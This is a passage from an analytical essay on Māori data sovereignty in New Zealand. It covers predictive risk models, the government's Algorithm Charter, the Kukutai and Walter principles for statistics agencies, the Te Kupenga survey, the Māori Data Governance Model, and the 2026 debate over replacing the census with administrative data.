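Supporters of these models can reply that human decisions are biased too. The rise in the Māori share from 40% to 60% came from human decisions. Walsh and colleagues describe how people generalise from very few cases, hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, and become more prejudiced when they are afraid. With a model, two people with the same record at least get the same score, whichever official is on duty. Officials can also use scores to direct help to those who need it most. Corrections' earlier methods did not necessarily direct rehabilitation to the highest-risk offenders. The Tribunal also warned against rejecting potentially sound approaches because officials had explained them badly or consulted too little.

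Treating people consistently does not correct a bad record. In the invented example, the model treated everyone in a district identically and still wrongly flagged four times as many people in group A. Walsh and colleagues also cite research showing that definitions of fairness conflict, so a model can't satisfy all of them at once. People may not be able to avoid a model either, since refusing to take part could mean losing access to a public service.

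The case for prediction is fairly strong when an agency can check the predicted outcome independently and uses the score to offer help that people can refuse. It is much weaker when scores based on past enforcement lead to more enforcement, because the feedback in the invented example could then occur in practice.

### Attempts to set rules

In October 2019 the New Zealand government released a draft Algorithm Charter, a set of voluntary commitments for public agencies, for public comment. Te Mana Raraunga, the network that Kukutai helped to found, responded in February 2020 with its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter*, which called a charter "insufficient to protect Māori rights and interests". The network asked for regulation, with means of accountability and redress, and for Māori governance at every level.

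The network objected that the draft assumed algorithms were useful without evidence that they helped Māori. Agencies would check "periodically" for bias, but the draft did not say how often, who would oversee them independently or what people could do if the checks found bias. The network also argued that publishing how an algorithm works does not show that using it is fair or acceptable to the people affected.

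The government adopted the charter in July 2020, after changing at least one thing the network had criticised. The draft did not refer directly to the Treaty, but the final version commits agencies to reflecting the Treaty's principles. Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Māori algorithmic sovereignty*, point out that the final version promises to embed a Māori perspective without giving Māori a right to take part. It also sets Māori data sovereignty aside as a complex matter needing separate consideration.

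Brown and colleagues propose that algorithms which use Māori data, or which agencies apply to Māori, be subject to Māori laws and governance. Their principles include a right to challenge results and require free, prior and informed consent from any Māori community to which an agency applies an algorithm. They don't explain who would give that consent for a national system covering people from many iwi.

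They also define "colonising bias" as prejudice or injustice against an Indigenous group that results from colonisation and leads to bad outcomes for the group. Under this definition, even a model that measured risk perfectly could show colonising bias if colonisation had caused the differences in risk. Better detection would fix the problem in the invented example, but not this kind of bias. An agency would have to change how it used the scores or address the inequality itself.

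More recent work has tried to put such principles into practice. In *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems* (2025), O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues advise developers to involve affected communities early, set baselines, write tests and give people a way to report problems. They assume that organisations will keep commissioning algorithms and do not ask whether a particular one should exist. Te Mana Raraunga had criticised the draft charter for much the same assumption. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori organisation that published the Māori Data Governance Model, released its own AI framework in October 2025.

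Government policy has moved more slowly in this direction. In a July 2025 presentation, Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data and AI, noted that the government's AI strategy mentioned neither the Treaty nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

In 2026, Prehn, Carlson, Walter and colleagues argued more broadly that AI will not benefit Indigenous peoples equitably unless it is grounded in Indigenous data sovereignty and Indigenous governance of AI systems. RoC*RoI is a partial counterexample. Corrections stopped raising Māori offenders' scores on the basis of ethnicity while a Māori claim was before the Tribunal, without giving Māori authority over the data. But the claimant had to know that the formula used ethnicity, and bias that enters through a person's district or past convictions is much harder for an outsider to spot.

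## What Kukutai wants measured instead, and who would decide

In 2015 Kukutai and Walter proposed five principles for changing official statistics agencies. The principles are meant to widen what John Taylor calls the "recognition space", the small overlap between what an Indigenous people means by wellbeing and what a government knows how to report. Some communities have run their own surveys, including the Yawuru people of Western Australia, who were frustrated with the official figures. But Kukutai and Walter do not want Indigenous peoples to abandon official statistics, because a people that opted out completely would lose its visibility to government.

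### Five principles for statistics agencies

Recognising geographic diversity means publishing figures for the places Indigenous people live in and belong to. Australian official statistics focused on remote communities, although three in four Indigenous Australians lived in cities and regional areas.

Recognising cultural diversity means treating Indigenous peoples as distinct peoples with rights, and one extra question may not achieve that. Some Australian reports had begun to include Indigenous languages. But because of colonisation, few Indigenous people outside remote areas spoke their own language, so those figures were little help in identifying which nation most people belonged to.

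Kukutai and Walter also want agencies to recognise other ways of knowing a people, which includes replacing deficit accounts with strengths-based ones. This is partly because they think strengths-based measures make it easier to find out what could bring about change. Stats NZ came closest with the first results of its Te Kupenga survey, which covered cultural identity, family wellbeing, spirituality and ties to Māori networks.

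The fourth principle is to build capability in both statistical agencies and Indigenous communities. Agency staff need to understand how their own culture shapes what they consider a useful statistic, and communities need people who can analyse data. New Zealand had made it easier and cheaper for researchers to use individual-level census and administrative records. Kukutai and Walter expected this to do little for Māori, because so few Māori researchers had the statistical skills to use them.

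They call Indigenous decision-making "arguably" the most important principle. They base this on self-determination and on articles of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples about taking part in decisions through a people's own institutions. They argue that an advisory committee that rarely meets and can't bind the agency falls short of that standard. In 2014 the Māori group that advised New Zealand's Government Statistician was disbanded. The ranking also makes practical sense, since an agency that keeps all the power can adopt the other four principles and later drop them.

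### A survey built around Māori wellbeing

Whetu Wereta, Darin Bishop and others developed the Māori Statistics Framework, which Statistics New Zealand published as a discussion document in 2002. It was an early attempt to produce statistics "for Māori" rather than just about them. The agency's Te Kupenga survey had the same aim, and Māori researchers, communities, iwi and policymakers contributed substantially to its design. It first ran after the 2013 census and surveyed more than 5,000 Māori adults.

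Te Kupenga's questions about whānau show what a Māori-defined measure can add. Earlier studies had mostly used household arrangements as a stand-in for whānau, often to describe problems. Te Kupenga let researchers study whom people counted as their whānau and how well they thought it was doing. When Kukutai and other Māori researchers analysed the answers, they found that household measures were a poor proxy for whānau relationships, and that policies based on them might have limited relevance.

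For example, a mother and two children might live next door to grandparents who mind the children every day. A standard table would record a one-parent household, a common indicator of disadvantage. A whānau measure could include the grandparents and the mother's own view of how the family is doing. Both descriptions are accurate, but an official who saw only the table might offer childcare the family doesn't need and overlook the grandparents, who may need support.

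The survey is limited by its sample size. The official classification lists more than 100 iwi and related groups, so a sample of 5,000 spread evenly among them would give about 50 people each, which is too few for most of the planning an iwi might want to do.

Māori influenced the questions in Te Kupenga but could not make the government keep running the survey. In 2015, Kukutai and Walter warned that it could become a one-off, because the government had confirmed the budget for the 2018 census but not for a second survey. Stats NZ did repeat it in 2018, but had no plans to do so in 2023. In December 2025, Kukutai still listed only the 2013 and 2018 surveys.

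### The Māori Data Governance Model

Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023), in *Māori Data Governance Model*, turned the principle of Indigenous decision-making into a plan for the whole public service. The work came out of an agreement between Stats NZ and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, part of a national forum of iwi chairs. Its stated aim is "data for self-determination", which means that iwi and other Māori groups could use data to pursue their own goals. The plan has eight parts:

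- Workforce: train more Māori data specialists, and teach all staff to recognise deficit analysis.
- Infrastructure: share decisions about data systems with Māori, and rely less on large central stores.
- Collection: collect only what has a clear purpose and serves a Māori priority.
- Protection: protect the privacy of groups as well as individuals.
- Access, sharing and return: let Māori decide who can use Māori data, and return some of it to them.
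- Use: seek consent for new uses, and start with questions that Māori want answered.
- Quality: adopt standards that Māori define, and hold agencies to them.
- Classification: settle what counts as Māori data and which kinds need special protection.

The legal argument is that Māori data is a taonga, or treasure, which the Treaty obliges the Crown to protect. The Waitangi Tribunal was more cautious in a 2021 report on a trade agreement. It found that the Crown had a heightened duty to protect Māori interests in the digital domain, but did not specify which kinds of data are taonga in their own right.

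To examine deficit analysis, Kukutai and colleagues apply Walter's BADDR list to a 2010 Ministry of Social Development report. The ministry worked out how many adult offenders had earlier been in contact with child protection or youth justice services, and what they cost the government. It used no case notes or information about the offenders' circumstances. Kukutai and colleagues argue that this made costly individuals look like the problem and left out the failures of the services around them.

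Their other example suggests that better categories are not enough. The 1991 census asked about iwi, which gave iwi leaders useful information, but a researcher named Gould then used the answers to rank the 16 largest iwi on socio-economic indicators. Gould suggested that Ngāi Tahu came first because of its long contact with Europeans, and that Waikato did badly partly because it had resisted European education and medicine after its land was confiscated. A correlation across 16 groups can't establish these causes, and the confiscation itself is an obvious alternative explanation for Waikato's position.

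During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the Ministry of Health supplied vaccination data for very small areas through Te Whata, a data platform that iwi designed for their own use, and iwi used the data to decide which streets to visit. Figures showing where people are unvaccinated are close to deficit data because they describe a lack, but these were useful because the people they described could act on them. This supports Kukutai and Walter's decision to put control above the choice of measures.

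The Model proposes a public, plain-language register of algorithms that might harm Māori. Māori would have the right to know whether their data had helped train a system, and to question and influence how it worked. The Model also acknowledges that for some problems, no intervention may be better than a bad one.

They warn that the Model could become voluntary guidance without real authority behind it. One option they describe is a Chief Māori Data Steward, with capacities that would match those of the official who leads the government's data system. They also see a need for new legislation.

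Adoption has been limited. Kukutai told the Tribunal that Payments NZ, which governs the country's core payment systems, had adapted the Model for its own purposes. Researchers, including Kukutai, had turned it into a checklist for health data and used it to assess the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. But Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Model's publisher, was still calling on the Crown to implement it fully. Kukutai said there were "no valid reasons not to", but acknowledged that this would take considerable money for infrastructure and training, which is a reason for a government to hesitate.

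### The census as a test

The 2018 census missed more than 30% of Māori. Stats NZ filled the gaps with records from other agencies, but some of the results, including those on iwi, were of low quality. An agency may have a record of someone's age and address but not their iwi. Iwi technicians later worked with Stats NZ to estimate counts for each iwi.

For the 2023 census, the government funded iwi to collect responses in two areas, including the Far North. This was the first time Stats NZ had let iwi lead part of an official statistical exercise. Kukutai cites a Radio New Zealand report whose headline gave Māori participation rates of "up to 92 percent" in the pilot areas. That figure is encouraging, but it is a maximum rather than an average. A fair test would compare the pilot areas with similar places where Stats NZ had spent as much on ordinary collection. Without that comparison, it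 is hard to separate the effect of iwi leadership from the effect of extra money.

In June 2025 the government announced that it would stop holding a full census and rely mainly on administrative data. The Minister of Statistics, Shane Reti, blamed rising costs, falling response rates and disruption from natural disasters, according to Inside Government's *Legislative wake-up call for Census* (2026). Officials also wanted to publish census statistics every year instead of every five years. The traditional census's failure to serve Māori well in 2018 strengthens their case.

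Kukutai objects that agencies do not design health, tax and welfare records to produce statistics, so the change would probably widen the gaps in Māori and iwi data. She and Walter had raised the issue in 2015, when a Stats NZ study found that administrative data recorded ethnicity for only 65% of individuals. She also objects on grounds of consent, because people generate records whenever they deal with an agency, often without knowing how the government will use them. According to the official *Regulatory Impact Statement Modernising the census*, Te Kāhui Raraunga feared that data on Māori descent, iwi and the Māori language would become less accurate, particularly for smaller iwi.

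The government planned to add an annual survey that would grow to 60,000 households, about 3% of the roughly 2 million in New Zealand. An iwi with 1,000 members living in the country could expect about 30 to be in the sample. If half of those 30 said they spoke Māori, the true share could plausibly be from about a third to two-thirds. Combining five years of answers would narrow the range to roughly 42–58%, but would lose the benefit of annual figures. Stats NZ also promised "tailored solutions" for Māori, which might help, although Te Kāhui Raraunga told Parliament that these depended on trust.

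The change would also affect Te Kupenga, because Stats NZ has drawn the survey's sample from people who took part in the census. Without a full census, Stats NZ would need another way to find respondents.

New Zealand's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026) would write the annual census into law. It would require the Government Statistician to "engage with Māori" at least every three years and to use what they say to inform decisions. This is still consultation by Kukutai and Walter's standard, because the Statistician would make the final choice.

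The select committee that examined the bill argued that leaving that choice with the Statistician protects official figures from political pressure, which is a good reason. Iwi also have an interest in the numbers. The allocation of fisheries assets, for example, relied on iwi population figures, so an iwi that ran its own count could gain from a high one. Independent checks could reduce the risk of inflated counts. Sharing decisions about which questions to ask and who may use the answers would also threaten the Statistician's independence less than sharing control of the count.

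The committee's majority recommended passing the bill, but Labour and the Greens opposed it. Labour wanted an independent review first, and the Greens wanted at least one more physical census, in 2028. A companion measure, New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026), would change reserved provisions of electoral law. *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that the census change needed the support of three-quarters of MPs. *Government census changes on hold after Labour pulls support* (interest.co.nz, 2026) reports that the plan had stalled by August.

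The existing law therefore still requires a census every fifth year, and the last one was in 2023. Stats NZ had indicated that it would be too late to run a 2028 census in the normal way. A former Government Statistician thought it could be done despite concerns about funding, according to interest.co.nz's *Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028 census* (2026).

The November 2026 election did not settle the matter. In the final count, the three governing parties and the other parties won 65 seats each, and there was still no new government at the end of the month, according to News Wire's *Chris Hipkins puts off a decision on his Labour leadership* (2026). A three-quarters majority of the 130 MPs is 98 votes, so the governing parties would need at least 33 from the other side.

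### Who should be able to see the figures

Kukutai's evidence to the Tribunal seems to contain a tension. She said that Māori women have a right to be "made statistically visible, on our own terms", but she did not ask the Crown for more data or for open access to every breakdown.

"On our own terms" means that Māori would decide which figures to produce and who could see them, though they could still share data with the Crown. Many of the missing figures could be produced by tabulating existing data by both ethnicity and gender. Kukutai looks mainly to iwi and other Māori organisations for information that nobody collects, such as more detail on the lives of Māori women within their whānau and iwi.

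Kukutai criticises the Crown for its lack of commitment to collecting culturally informed data, and describes Māori data sovereignty as only a "partial solution" to the gaps. Publicly available figures let people hold a government to account without asking anyone's permission, so if a Māori authority restricted a data set, Māori women who disagreed with the authority's leaders might find it harder to make their case. She did not explain in her evidence how such an authority would represent women, an important omission because the inquiry was about their exclusion from decisions.

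### Need, surveillance and cost

A positive measure can hide need. People in cold, overcrowded homes may say their whānau is doing well, and a minister could quote the result as a reason not to build houses. Kukutai and Walter would keep the inequality figures as well. Analysts can combine the two by linking Te Kupenga answers to census records to see whether people who rate their whānau highly are also living in hardship. Agencies would have to publish both results for this to work.

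Linking records raises the worry that the state will learn too much. A survey about spirituality and family ties also gives the government new information, and Māori have reason to be wary, given how officials used earlier counts. Under the Model, agencies would collect only the minimum, explain why they are collecting it and return data they no longer need. A survey at least lets people know what they are being asked, unlike the reuse of administrative data.

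Strict consent rules also have drawbacks. New Zealand now allocates school funding using an Equity Index, which estimates how disadvantaged each school's students are from 27 variables in linked government records. Kukutai and colleagues object that the students never opted in. But if families had to opt in, those with the least trust in government might stay out, and their schools could lose money. The index looks like a good candidate for an exception to active consent, which the Model allows provided that agencies justify it clearly and involve Māori in the decision.

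Cost may be the hardest problem. Kukutai and colleagues acknowledge that many iwi can't afford the staff and technology to hold and use their own data, so better-funded iwi would probably start first. Canada's federal government committed CA$73 million in 2020 to a First Nations data strategy that includes regional centres. Kukutai suggested that New Zealand could redirect some of the savings from ending the full census, but she gave no estimate of what iwi-run collection would cost nationwide, and with the census change stalled, those savings may not come. Reaching Māori in cities is another difficulty. About 85% of Māori lived in urban areas when Kukutai and Walter wrote in 2015, many of them presumably outside their own iwi's territory, and the 2023 pilot covered only two areas.
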